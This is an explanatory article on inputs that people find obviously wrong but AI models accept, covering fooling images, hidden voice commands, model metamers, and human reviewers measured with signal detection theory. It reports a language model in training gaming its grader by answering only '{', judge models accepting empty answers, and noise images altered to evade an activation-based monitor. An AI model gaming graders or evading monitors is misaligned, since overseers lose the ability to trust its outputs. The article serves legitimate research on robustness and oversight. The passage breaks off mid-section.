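# When AI models accept inputs that people find obviously wrong

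## What does it mean for a model to accept an input that people find wrong?

A model accepts an input that people find wrong when it treats as valid something that any person would call noise, gibberish or a mistake. This can happen when models label photographs, transcribe speech, answer questions or grade other models' answers, although a person would agree with the result on most inputs. Researchers have documented such disagreements for more than a decade, first in images and later in speech and text. The disagreements matter for AI safety because human oversight often depends on a person checking a system's inputs or outputs, which helps only if the person can see that something is wrong.

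The input can be an image, a sound or text. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that look like television static, and a leading image classifier of the time labelled them as familiar things such as a lion with near certainty. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, played a garbled sound that almost no listener could understand, and a speech recogniser recognised it as a command to take a picture. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a language model on mathematics problems while a second model graded its answers. The model being trained eventually submitted only "{" as its answer, and the grader marked it correct.

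### What the model does

From here on, "acceptance" means that a model treats an input as valid. The effect differs between cases. The image classifier only attached a confident label. A phone that accepts a garbled command acts on it, and Carlini and colleagues say it might post its owner's location, switch to airplane mode or open a malicious web page. The mathematics grader approved an answer, and because approval was the reward in that training run, it pushed the other model towards giving the same answer again.

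The classifier scores every label it can assign and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Its confidence is the share for the label it picks, so a confidence of 0.99 means that this label far outscored the others. It doesn't mean that the picture resembles a lion, or anything the classifier has processed before. A model's training distribution is the range of material from which developers drew its training examples. For the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues fooled, this was 1.3 million natural images in 1,000 categories. Static is well outside that range, so it is an out-of-distribution input.

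*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic graders, defines acceptance formally. A grader receives a question x and a response y and returns a reward R(x, y), which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. A separate quantity c(x, y) equals 1 if the response is actually correct. An accepted error is any case with R = 1 and c = 0. This definition works because mathematics questions have answers that don't depend on the grader. An image of static has no true label in that sense. When people call "lion" the wrong label for it, they are judging by what they see, so "wrong" means something slightly different in the two cases.

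### What the person objects to

People's objections also need to be defined carefully, because "I cannot recognise this", "this looks unusual" and "this is incorrect" are different judgements, and researchers often measure one but report another.

Whether an answer looks familiar to a reader is separate from whether it is correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave empty answers to judge models, which are language models that grade the output of other models. One of these answers was 解, which means "solution". A reader who knows no Chinese cannot recognise it, but a Chinese reader recognises it immediately and can tell that it is incorrect because it answers none of the questions. An answer can also look unusual and be right. Huang and colleagues give the example of "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours". Grading programs built on hand-written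 rules have trouble with such differences in form, and in Huang and colleagues' tests they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average.

Carlini and colleagues tested two of the judgements separately. To measure recognition, they asked listeners to write down the garbled commands. To test whether the sound passes for speech, they placed a garbled phrase between two normally spoken phrases and recorded whether listeners tried to transcribe it. Only 24% did. Even so, a person who leaves the garbled phrase blank may have heard something in it. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that people often know more about a stimulus than they can describe, so asking for a free description underestimates what they perceive.

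An anomaly is an item that differs from the usual ones in a way that a reviewer should catch. It might be an input, a line in a log or a pattern inside a model. What counts as an anomaly depends on what the reviewer is checking. For example, a correct answer in a strange format is an anomaly for someone checking formatting but not for someone checking the mathematics.

### Where people and models disagree

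Lepori and Firestone sort the inputs that trip up recognition systems into two types. A fooling input is one that people find meaningless but a model accepts as something familiar, like the static. A perturbed input is an ordinary one changed so slightly that people see or hear no difference, though the model's response changes. Their examples of perturbed inputs are an orange that one model classifies as a missile and a piece of music that another transcribes as "Call 911 now".

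A perturbed input x′ is an altered version of an image x that a model f correctly labels as y. The alteration normally succeeds if the distance D(x, x′) stays below some small limit and f(x′) is no longer y. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses both conditions, so the distance must exceed a large limit and the label must stay the same. The resulting pictures become coloured noise, while the model keeps its original label at a confidence of about 1. Most of the evidence that people can't recognise them is indirect. At the largest change on one set of small photographs, a second, independently trained model got 48.5% right, and the only human test was a pilot with five people. These pictures are a useful but odd case, because the label is in a sense still correct, since each one started as a picture of the thing the label names.

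D is calculated from pixel values, and Borji warns that it is an unreliable guide to how alike two pictures look. Finding out whether people can see a change requires asking them.

Putting the human judgement on one side and the model's response on the other gives four combinations:

| | Model accepts the input | Model flags the input, or its response changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary to people | A clear photograph of a lion, labelled "lion" | The same photograph with invisible changes, labelled "library" |
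| Odd to people | Static, labelled "lion" with near certainty | A lone colon offered as an answer, which a specially trained judge model marks wrong |

The model accepts the altered photograph of a lion quite confidently as a library, and doesn't flag it at all. The photograph is in the right-hand column because the model's response no longer matches what people see.

An input's cell in the table also depends on the model, even when people find the input equally odd in each case. On one set of questions in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the judge model Llama-3-70B accepted a lone colon as a correct answer 77% of the time. A judge that the researchers had retrained on examples of empty answers never accepted it.

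Human inspection is most likely to help when an input looks odd to people but the model accepts it. A person can recognize the static or the colon just by looking, without tools or expertise in how the model works, and so has information that the model's response lacks. This only works if someone looks at the inputs, however. Any reader would spot a bare colon in the space for an answer, yet Zhao and colleagues first came across the problem when a training run collapsed.

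People are least likely to notice a mistake when the input seems ordinary to them but the model responds to it differently. Someone who examines the altered photograph of a lion will see a lion, however long or carefully they look, because by definition there is nothing unusual for them to see. They can detect the mistake only from the model's response. A reviewer will notice it at once if the photograph appears next to the caption "library", but will pass the photograph if it appears alone. Similarly, the person listening to the music finds out when the phone starts dialling.

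The remaining inputs are those that look ordinary to people and that the model accepts. Most of them are fine, but some are errors that people and the model both miss. Comparing their judgments won't reveal these errors, so finding them requires an outside fact, such as the identity of the person in a photograph.

### Measuring a reviewer

The European Union's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to an automated decision doesn't by itself produce better outcomes. How much a reviewer improves them has to be measured, usually with signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

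The framework starts from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of anomalous items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary items that the reviewer flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. The measure that combines them is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell anomalous items from ordinary ones.

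The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) has a worked example about memory for faces that applies directly here. Suppose two reviewers each examine 25 anomalous and 25 ordinary items. Anna flags 21 of the anomalies and 4 of the ordinary items, for rates of 0.84 and 0.16. Ben flags nearly all the anomalies but also half of the ordinary items, for rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Averaged over both kinds of item, Anna is right 84% of the time and Ben 74%, but they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart, because Anna's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and Ben's is 2 − 0 = 2. They differ in their criterion, which is the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before flagging an item, and Ben's is lower.

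An organisation's choice between Anna and Ben depends partly on the base rate, which is how common anomalies are among the items reviewed. If 10 items in 1,000 are anomalous, Anna will catch about 8 of them and raise about 158 false alarms, so roughly one in 20 of her flags is real. Ben will catch nearly all 10 but raise 495 false alarms, so only about one in 50 of his flags is real. Ben may still be the right choice if a single miss would be catastrophic and somebody has time to check about 500 flags.

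The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters most when performance changes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a hit rate can fall for two reasons. The reviewer may have become worse at telling items apart, in which case false alarms rise, or only more reluctant to flag them, in which case false alarms fall too. An experiment can't distinguish these explanations if it records only hits or if false alarms were close to zero from the start.

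The same ambiguity affects automated reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, illustrates its measures with a checker that rejects 99% of bad recommendations (hits) and 58% of good ones (false alarms). Its d′ would be about 2.1, hardly better than Anna's or Ben's, although the hit rate alone would suggest an excellent checker. The study also records whether a checker that rejects a bad recommendation names the rule the recommendation broke, because a checker that rejects too readily will catch many errors by accident.

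Face recognition offers a test of how well people catch errors that a machine has let through. These systems score how similar two photographs are and declare a match if the score passes a threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) took pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial systems would wrongly match, and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed one person or two. An answer of "not sure" counted as catching the error. Volunteers caught more than 90% of the false matches with a loose threshold, which lets through between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 mismatched pairs, but about 79% with a strict one, which lets through between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They also rejected about a third of the genuine matches. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they told genuine matches from false ones,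 fell from 1.81 with the loose threshold to 1.24 with the strict one.

The most likely interpretation is that a stricter threshold removes the mistakes people would have found easy to spot and leaves the pairs that look alike to people too. So a better machine can make its human checker's job harder. How much harder depends on the machine. At the strict setting, d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across four systems of similar accuracy. The percentages probably don't transfer to an airport or a police station. Nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw were mismatches, which may have made people more likely to answer "different", and the volunteers didn't know what the machine had decided.

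### Where people look

People can check on an AI system by inspecting its inputs, transcripts or activations. An anomaly may be obvious in one of these and missing from another.

Inputs are the images, sounds and text given to a model. Transcripts record the system's messages, any reasoning text it wrote before answering, its calls to other software and the results of those calls. The garbled voice command is obviously wrong as an input, since anyone in the room hears a burst of noise, but in a written log it would appear as "okay google, take a picture", an ordinary request. The altered photograph of the lion looks normal to a person, and the mistake is obvious only in the transcript. The lone "{" is an answer that one model wrote and another graded, so it is both part of the first model's transcript and an input to the grader.

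Activations are the numbers a model computes internally between input and output. A single image may produce millions of them, so people can't read them directly and rely on tools that summarise them or compare them with the activations for ordinary inputs. Activations can hold information that the output lacks. Checks based on the model's confidence flagged none of Borji's noise pictures, while a check that measured how far the activations lay from those of normal images flagged all of them. Borji then altered the pictures to evade that check, and they passed it while the model still gave them the same labels.

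## Why do models accept images and sounds that people cannot recognise?

Models accept images and sounds that people cannot recognise mainly because training teaches them to tell familiar categories apart but barely constrains how they respond to anything else. An unrecognisable input can still contain the features that separate one category from the rest. Researchers found this first by building images to fool classifiers, and later by comparing the activations that natural and artificial inputs produce.

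### Images evolved to fool a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues made their images with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts from random images, alters them at random, and keeps an altered image whenever the classifier gives it a higher score for some category than it gave any earlier image. Nobody looks at the images during the search, so nothing steers it towards or away from pictures that people would recognise.

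Nguyen and colleagues first tested a small network that reads handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. Within 50 generations, every run had produced, for each of the ten digits, static that the network labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The network had learned from only 60,000 images, so they suspected that a larger training set would fix the problem. They repeated the experiment on AlexNet, which had learned from a far larger collection of photographs called ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the static across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, and the search reached 99% for only 45 of them, including "lion".

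Regular patterns were far more effective. A second version of the program stored each image as a formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs, and many images passed 99.99%. The patterns often contained some feature of the named object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The researchers judged that people wouldn't recognise the images but didn't test this, and someone who knows the label can often see the resemblance.

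Many of the patterns repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so extra rows of stitching, for example, had raised its confidence that the image was a baseball. If the network had learned the overall structure of a baseball, the extra rows should have lowered its confidence.

### Deciding from a few pixels

Evolved images are artificial, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with ordinary photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they use "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier assigns an image to a category with high confidence based on parts of the image that mean nothing to people.

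One method blanks out an image's pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduces the classifier's confidence, until 5% of the image is left. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, that is about 51 pixels out of 1,024. A network called ResNet18 was 95.2% accurate on the full photographs and 94.8% accurate on these remnants, and was on average slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the remnants got 19.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get roughly 94% of the intact photographs right.

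The researchers removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs. The remaining pixels were often near the edge of the picture, away from the object. The pixels that were enough for the model to classify an image as "pizza" mostly showed the plate and table, and those for "traffic light" showed sky.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remnants, and these reached about 95% accuracy on the remnants of unseen test images. They conclude that the surviving pixels carry real regularities of the dataset. Some of that accuracy may come from the selection itself, since a trained network chose which pixels to keep and its choices could reveal the label. But networks trained on a random 5% of pixels, where the selection couldn't reveal the label, still got about 51% right, five times the rate of guessing. So even scattered pixels hold a good deal of usable information. Relying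 on it doesn't hurt a classifier's accuracy in training or on the usual tests, but does on pictures from a source where the sky and the traffic light don't go together.

### Why confidence need not fall

Both results follow from how a classifier learns and how it reports its answer.

Training adjusts the network so that the correct label for each photograph scores higher relative to the others. If no other category combines orange with blue in the same way, the network can recognise starfish by that combination and ignore the number of arms. Nguyen and colleagues explain this in terms of probabilities. Their classifiers are discriminative models, which learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model would also learn p(x), the probability of encountering the image at all, which a discriminative classifier does not compute. An image of static would have a very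 low p(x), so a generative model could discount whatever label it had assigned.

The model has to give every picture a label. The evolved pictures have 256 × 256 pixels with three values each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 470,000 digits. Training sets the boundaries between categories using 1.3 million examples, but those boundaries also divide up all the other possible pictures. Most of the pictures that fall in the "lion" category look nothing like a lion, and the model labels them confidently if they are far from any boundary.

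The classifier also has no way to answer "none of these". With K labels and a score f for each, the shares that serve as its confidence are:

confidence in label k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores. In a classifier with three labels, scores of 12, 7 and 7 give a confidence of 0.987 in the first label, and so do scores of −10, −15 and −15. Even if low scores for every label meant that an image resembled nothing in the training data, converting the scores to confidences would remove that information.

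Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common type of network, the gaps between the scores for different labels grow as inputs get stranger. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region it computes its scores by a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From there on each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising score pulls ahead of the rest without limit and confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels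 have identical rows in V. Identical rows would be very unusual in a trained network.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore took random noise, scaled it until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, and forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

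Networks vary more in their confidence on noise that nobody has optimised. The same network had an average confidence of 0.949 on test photographs and 0.825 on smoothed noise, while a digit-reading network's average fell from 0.991 to 0.463. AlexNet's median confidence on evolved static was also low. Confidence does sometimes fall on inputs far from the training data, but nothing in ordinary training ensures this, and a search can usually find inputs where it stays high. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the input that produced the highest confidence, both networks averaged 1.000.

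An obvious fix is to give the model a category for meaningless images. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a 1,001st category filled with fooling images, and the median confidence that new evolved patterns could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same fix did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining on them. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred with the same kind of formula, in the fooling category, so it was partly detecting the program's style rather than a lack of meaning.

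Hein and colleagues tried training a network on noise, rewarding it for spreading its confidence evenly across the labels. Its average confidence on noise fell to 0.100, an even split over ten labels, but stayed at about 0.76 on photographs from a related collection that showed things outside the ten categories. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably constructed extra class stops confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 far from the training data. A network that meets this guarantee can still be much too confident about a particular piece of static. Another option is a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs, but a detector that uses only the network's confidence scores can miss inputs about which the network is wrongly confident.

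### Matching the activations of a natural input

All of this concerns the labels and scores at the end of the network. Model metamers are a way to find out whether the earlier stages kept what a person would need to recognise the input.

The term "metamers" comes from the study of colour vision, where it means lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Such lights exist because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a model. The pair reveals one of the model's invariances, which are changes to the input that leave its response the same. If people have the same invariances, they should recognise the artificial input as the same kind of thing as the natural one.

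Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, start with a photograph or a recording of speech and store its activations, A, at one stage of a network. They then feed in white noise and obtain a second set of activations, A′. The quantity to minimise is the normalised distance

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Zero would be a perfect match. Gradient descent works out how to alter every pixel or sound sample so that the distance shrinks slightly, makes the alteration, and repeats this 24,000 times. The network itself never changes. Because the match is only ever approximate, the researchers kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to be closer to the original's than chance would allow, judged against a million random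 pairs of training examples on three different measures, and the network had to give it the same label as the original.

The people in the experiments then had to name what they saw or heard. Feather and colleagues didn't ask whether the metamer and the original seemed identical, because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably discard details that people notice. It would fail that stricter test even if it recognised objects exactly as people do.

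The main image experiment used 22 participants and five networks trained on ImageNet. A second used 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets. The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, clock and truck. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then clicked one of 16 icons. Participants had to choose even when unsure, and guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In the sound experiment, 20 participants listened to two-second clips made from two word-recognition networks that each begin with a simulation of the inner ear. They had to identify the word in the middle of the clip from 793 options, so guessing would be right about once in 800 tries.

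People could generally recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photograph or recording, but recognition fell from stage to stage. At the last stages of the image networks, people scored close to chance, while the networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised natural images. People's mistakes at those stages had no detectable pattern, which is consistent with guessing. Recognition of the sounds also dropped sharply at late stages, where the metamers sounded like noise. In a forced-choice test like this, a trace of the right colour or outline can raise a score above chance, so scores near chance mean that the metamers contained very little that people could use to recognise them.

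The late stages matter because each stage receives only what the previous one passes on. If two inputs produce the same activations at one stage, no later stage can distinguish them, so a network can add invariances but can't lose them. Early stages discard little information, but by the late stages the network has discarded a great deal, and the remaining information determines the label. A late metamer is noise that shares this remaining information with a photograph of, say, a bear. A monitor that read activations only from the matched stage onwards would therefore have almost no information for distinguishing the two inputs, although they can still differ at earlier stages.

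Metamers are stronger evidence of a human-model gap than fooling images are, because a metamer made from a late stage of a network matches all of that stage's activations, while a fooling image only has to match one label. The way scores turn into confidence can explain much of a fooling image's success. Feather and colleagues also tested four networks trained without labels to produce similar activations for different crops of the same picture. People's recognition of these networks' metamers also fell towards chance at the final stages. Since the networks weren't trained to sort inputs into categories, the lack of a "none of these" answer can't be the whole cause. The researchers thought that generative models would probably reduce the problem, but in 2023 they knew of no way to build one that could support recognition at a human level.

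### Why other models fail on the same inputs

Networks don't all discard the same information. If they did, each network's metamers would be recognisable to the others. Feather and colleagues fed each network's metamers to all the others, and found that other networks generally couldn't label the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image network. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of sound networks, the metamers that other networks could recognise were largely the ones that people could recognise too.

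The researchers infer that much of the gap comes from invariances peculiar to a single model. A modern network has far more adjustable numbers than its training data can determine, so many different networks would fit the data equally well, and training produces one of them. These networks agree on natural photographs because the training data constrains their responses there, but they differ on other inputs. A metamer that starts from noise can therefore end up as an image that only the network used to generate it classifies as a bear. On this account, a person fails to recognise the metamer for much the same reason a second network does, which is that neither shares the first network's invariances.

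The pixel remnants fit this explanation well. The ResNet18 that Carter and colleagues used to select the pixels classified the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same data was only 25.8% accurate. The evolved patterns fit less well. When Nguyen and colleagues passed them between two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values, the second network gave the same label 64% of the time, compared with around 20% for two networks of different designs. When a pattern had to fool three designs at once, with their scores averaged, the search still reached 90% confidence in 231 categories. Some features, like red stitching on white, are evidently shared between models. Fooling images can exploit these or features specific to one model, so comparing the answers of several models helps to catch them but isn't a dependable defence.

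People may have private invariances too, in which case the metamer test would reflect a general property of recognition rather than a difference between people and machines. Nobody can check this directly, because making a person's metamers would require a complete record of that person's brain responses. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to their networks greatly reduced the private invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many private invariances people have.

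### What makes metamers more recognisable

Adversarial training helped most. It repeatedly searches for small changes to an image that would alter the network's answer, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. Metamers from image networks trained this way were clearly more recognisable to people, and to other networks, in every variant that Feather and colleagues tried. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so practice on noisier pictures alone doesn't explain the improvement. With sound, the gain was larger when the training program altered the output of the simulated ear than when it altered the raw recording. In every case, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images or speech.

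Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, resistance to small malicious changes did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the networks' metamers were, though one would expect it to. This is probably because the two properties involve opposite failures. A network resists small changes if it gives the same label to inputs that look the same to people. It passes the metamer test if people recognise inputs that are the same to the network as the same thing. Fixing one failure needn't fix the other. Similarly, a network can stop mislabelling perturbed inputs and still accept fooling inputs. Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also overinterpreted images.

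Changing the design of a network led to the same conclusion. Many image networks shrink a picture between stages without first smoothing it, which creates false patterns like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. Feather and colleagues compared a version of AlexNet that smooths first with one whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were equally resistant to small changes, but the smoothing network's metamers were much more recognisable, mainly at its middle stages.

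Training a network on pictures with altered textures, which makes it rely more on shape, did not make its metamers more recognisable to people. Networks that coped better with unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognisable metamers either. This comparison included several networks trained on very large datasets.

Carter and colleagues somewhat reduced overinterpretation by averaging several networks and by randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in training and testing. With either method, the classifier needed more of an image before it became confident. They consider both partial solutions because the misleading regularities are in the datasets.

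### Later tests and newer models

The way researchers construct metamers affects what they find. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that changing the formula that the search minimises can lead to very different conclusions about how well a network agrees with people. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* notes that any experiment uses only a small sample of a model's metamers, and that the procedure for generating them can strongly influence the result. This matters more for rankings of networks than for the basic finding, because a single piece of noise that a network can't distinguish from a bear, and that no person would call a bear, is enough to prove that the network has an invariance that people lack. Rankings also require measuring how much worse one network is than another, and that depends on which metamers the search finds.

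*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of private invariances by building a metamer against four networks in turn. If each network's peculiarities are its own, such an image should keep only what the four share. This worked for convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet50. Their late-stage metamers became recognisable, and other networks labelled about 42% of them correctly on average, compared with less than 20% for most of the group's earlier attempts.

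The method worked less well for vision transformers, a newer family of networks that compare all parts of an image with one another instead of scanning it with small local filters. Late metamers were unrecognisable whether they were made from a single transformer or from four standard transformers together. Four adversarially trained transformers produced pictures that looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them. Either the transformers share invariances that the other networks lack, or the search for metamers works poorly on transformers. Lukas and colleagues scored their pictures with other networks and automatic measures of image quality. They did not test human participants, so their statements about what people can recognise rest on the earlier correlation and on inspection of the pictures.

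*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, August 2026) measures the smallest change to an image that a person can reliably detect. The procedure starts with a natural photograph and changes it step by step along directions taken from the features of an adversarially trained ResNet50. A participant sees the original and the altered version in random order, then sees one of them again and reports which it was. The next change is smaller after correct answers and larger after a mistake, so the procedure settles on the smallest detectable change. Eight people took part, with the pictures placed 4 to 12 degrees away from where they were looking.

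Changes had to be larger for people to notice them along the network's early, low-level features than along its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network agrees with people less well at its early stages. Their results seem to reverse those of Feather and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. *MAME* measures how much the network's activations can change before people notice, while the recognition test measures whether people can still recognise an input when the activations stay the same. Both results can hold, because a network can be too sensitive to fine detail at its early stages and still discard too much information by its late ones. The new study also used a network already known for relatively recognisable metamers, measured texture-like summaries of its features, and tested peripheral vision, so it gives little reason to doubt the earlier result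 for standard networks.

There is little evidence on newer designs. Feather and colleagues included five networks trained on larger datasets, for which they cite work on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. People's recognition of those networks' metamers also fell to near chance at the last stages. Lukas and colleagues covered four transformer designs without human participants, and *MAME* used only the older ResNet50. There is even less evidence for sound. The human tests covered two convolutional word recognisers, and there seems to be no published metamer test of the transformers that now transcribe speech. None of these experiments included the large multimodal models that people now use to describe photographs or hold spoken conversations. The reasons for expecting private invariances apply to those models too, but nobody has measured how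 much their invariances differ from people's.

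## How much do people perceive in inputs made for machines?

People usually perceive something in these inputs, even when they would call them noise. How much they perceive depends on what researchers ask them to do. Almost nobody can write down the most heavily garbled voice commands, but listeners choosing between two answers are right about two times in three. People can also guess better than chance which label a classifier gave to a meaningless pattern, and unnoticed changes to a photograph can sway their choices very slightly. Researchers disagree about how much of what people perceive is also what the model responds to. It is also unclear whether perceiving something would help someone catch such an input.

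### Commands that listeners could not write down

The speech recognisers that early attacks targeted cut a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and reduced each slice to a short list of numbers describing roughly how much energy the sound had at different pitches. Later stages matched these lists to speech sounds and then to words. The lists left out most of the detail, so many different sounds produced nearly the same list, much as a photograph and its metamer produce nearly the same activations. Early hidden voice commands kept the features that the recogniser measured but lost many that listeners need, such as natural timing and smooth transitions between sounds.

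Carlini and colleagues tested two kinds of garbled command on online workers, who could replay each clip and earned a bonus for every correct transcription. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command. The researchers made the first kind without knowing how the recogniser they targeted, Google's, worked internally. Listeners understood about 41% of these commands, compared with 81% of normally spoken ones.

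That average combines very different results. Listeners understood the garbled "OK Google" 22% of the time and the garbled "turn on airplane mode" 24% of the time. They understood the garbled "call 911" 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the normal recording. The researchers had expected this clip to be unintelligible. They suggest that Americans may know the phrase so well that they recognise it even when it is garbled.

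The researchers designed the second kind of command using full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Only one of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning, while Sphinx recognised a command of this kind in 82 of 100 attempts. This is the main evidence for the claim that people hear nothing in such sounds. But about a quarter of the transcriptions shared at least one word with the command. Some of these matches were probably lucky guesses at common words, and a score that counts only whole meanings can't distinguish luck from partial understanding.

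*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) tested whether people could understand nonsense clips that Google Assistant had accepted. In the clips, a synthetic voice spoke made-up words that rhymed with real commands. Seventeen people gave valid answers about whether they heard any meaning in 12 such clips and two plain greetings and, if so, what it was. Three people recognised the command "turn on light". Nobody recognised any other command or the phrase that wakes the assistant, so there were three successes in 204 attempts. Eight people heard no meaning in any of the 12 clips.

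The clips consisted of English speech sounds, so these listeners can't have heard just noise. Some heard unrelated phrases, such as "hands off the yacht", and one spelled out some of the nonsense syllables. The assistant sometimes reported that it hadn't understood an input, but whenever it produced a transcription, it used real words. When the researchers said the invented phrase "voo terg spron" to it three times, it transcribed "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". So these listeners perceived the sounds quite well, and they were right not to hear a command in them.

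Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, report that their garbled audio succeeded against all 12 systems they tried. They call the audio unintelligible but ran no listening test. They argue that a small study would only add anecdotes to what hearing research has established, for example that people tend to hear irregular, discontinuous sound as noise. They also criticise the online test by Carlini and colleagues because it didn't control for the listeners' age, first language, hearing, equipment or surroundings.

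That criticism is fair, but most of those factors would make listeners do worse. They could make commands seem less intelligible than they are, but they can't explain why listeners would ever beat chance. General principles of hearing also can't show how intelligible a particular clip is. Carlini and colleagues misjudged "call 911" despite their experience with such sounds, and Lepori and Firestone describe the audio from Abdullah and colleagues as sounding like speech. Settling that disagreement would require a listening test.

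### Giving listeners a choice

Lepori and Firestone suspected that the near-zero score for the Sphinx commands had more to do with the task than with people's hearing. When people decide for themselves what to report, their answers depend on how motivated they are and what they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists have known for decades that people tested this way can know more than they report. For example, some people with damage to the brain's visual cortex say they can't see which way a line points, but answer correctly when they have to choose between horizontal and vertical.

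In a forced-choice test, participants cannot decline to answer. Lepori and Firestone used the same method as Carlini and colleagues to make new commands for Sphinx, and chose the version that should be hardest for people to understand. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments and planned the analyses in advance. About 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality, and the results stayed statistically significant when the researchers included those who failed.

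The first experiment used 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Listeners heard each garbled phrase and the same clip played backwards, and had to pick the one that contained English. The two clips had the same length, loudness and mix of pitches, so listeners couldn't use these to choose. They were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and about 93% of them got more than half of the pairs right. In a repeat of the experiment, with extra reminders about the instructions, listeners were right 63.8% of the time.

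A listener could do well on this test by picking the clip that seemed slightly more speech-like, even if neither sounded like speech. In the second experiment, listeners therefore heard one clip at a time and labelled it as speech or not. They were right 62.2% of the time (63.0% for forward clips and 61.5% for backward ones).

The next two experiments tested whether people understood any of the words. The researchers took the 20 phrases that listeners had classified best and removed the last word, so a clip might contain "It is no use crying over spilled". Listeners then chose between the missing word, "milk", and the ending of another phrase, such as "medicine". They were right 67.6% of the time. But they could replay the clip after reading the options, and garbled speech is much easier to make out when one has an idea of what to listen for. In the fourth experiment, the options therefore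 appeared only after the clip had finished. Listeners were right 67.8% of the time overall and 69.8% of the time on trials where they played the clip just once, so hints from the options don't explain the result.

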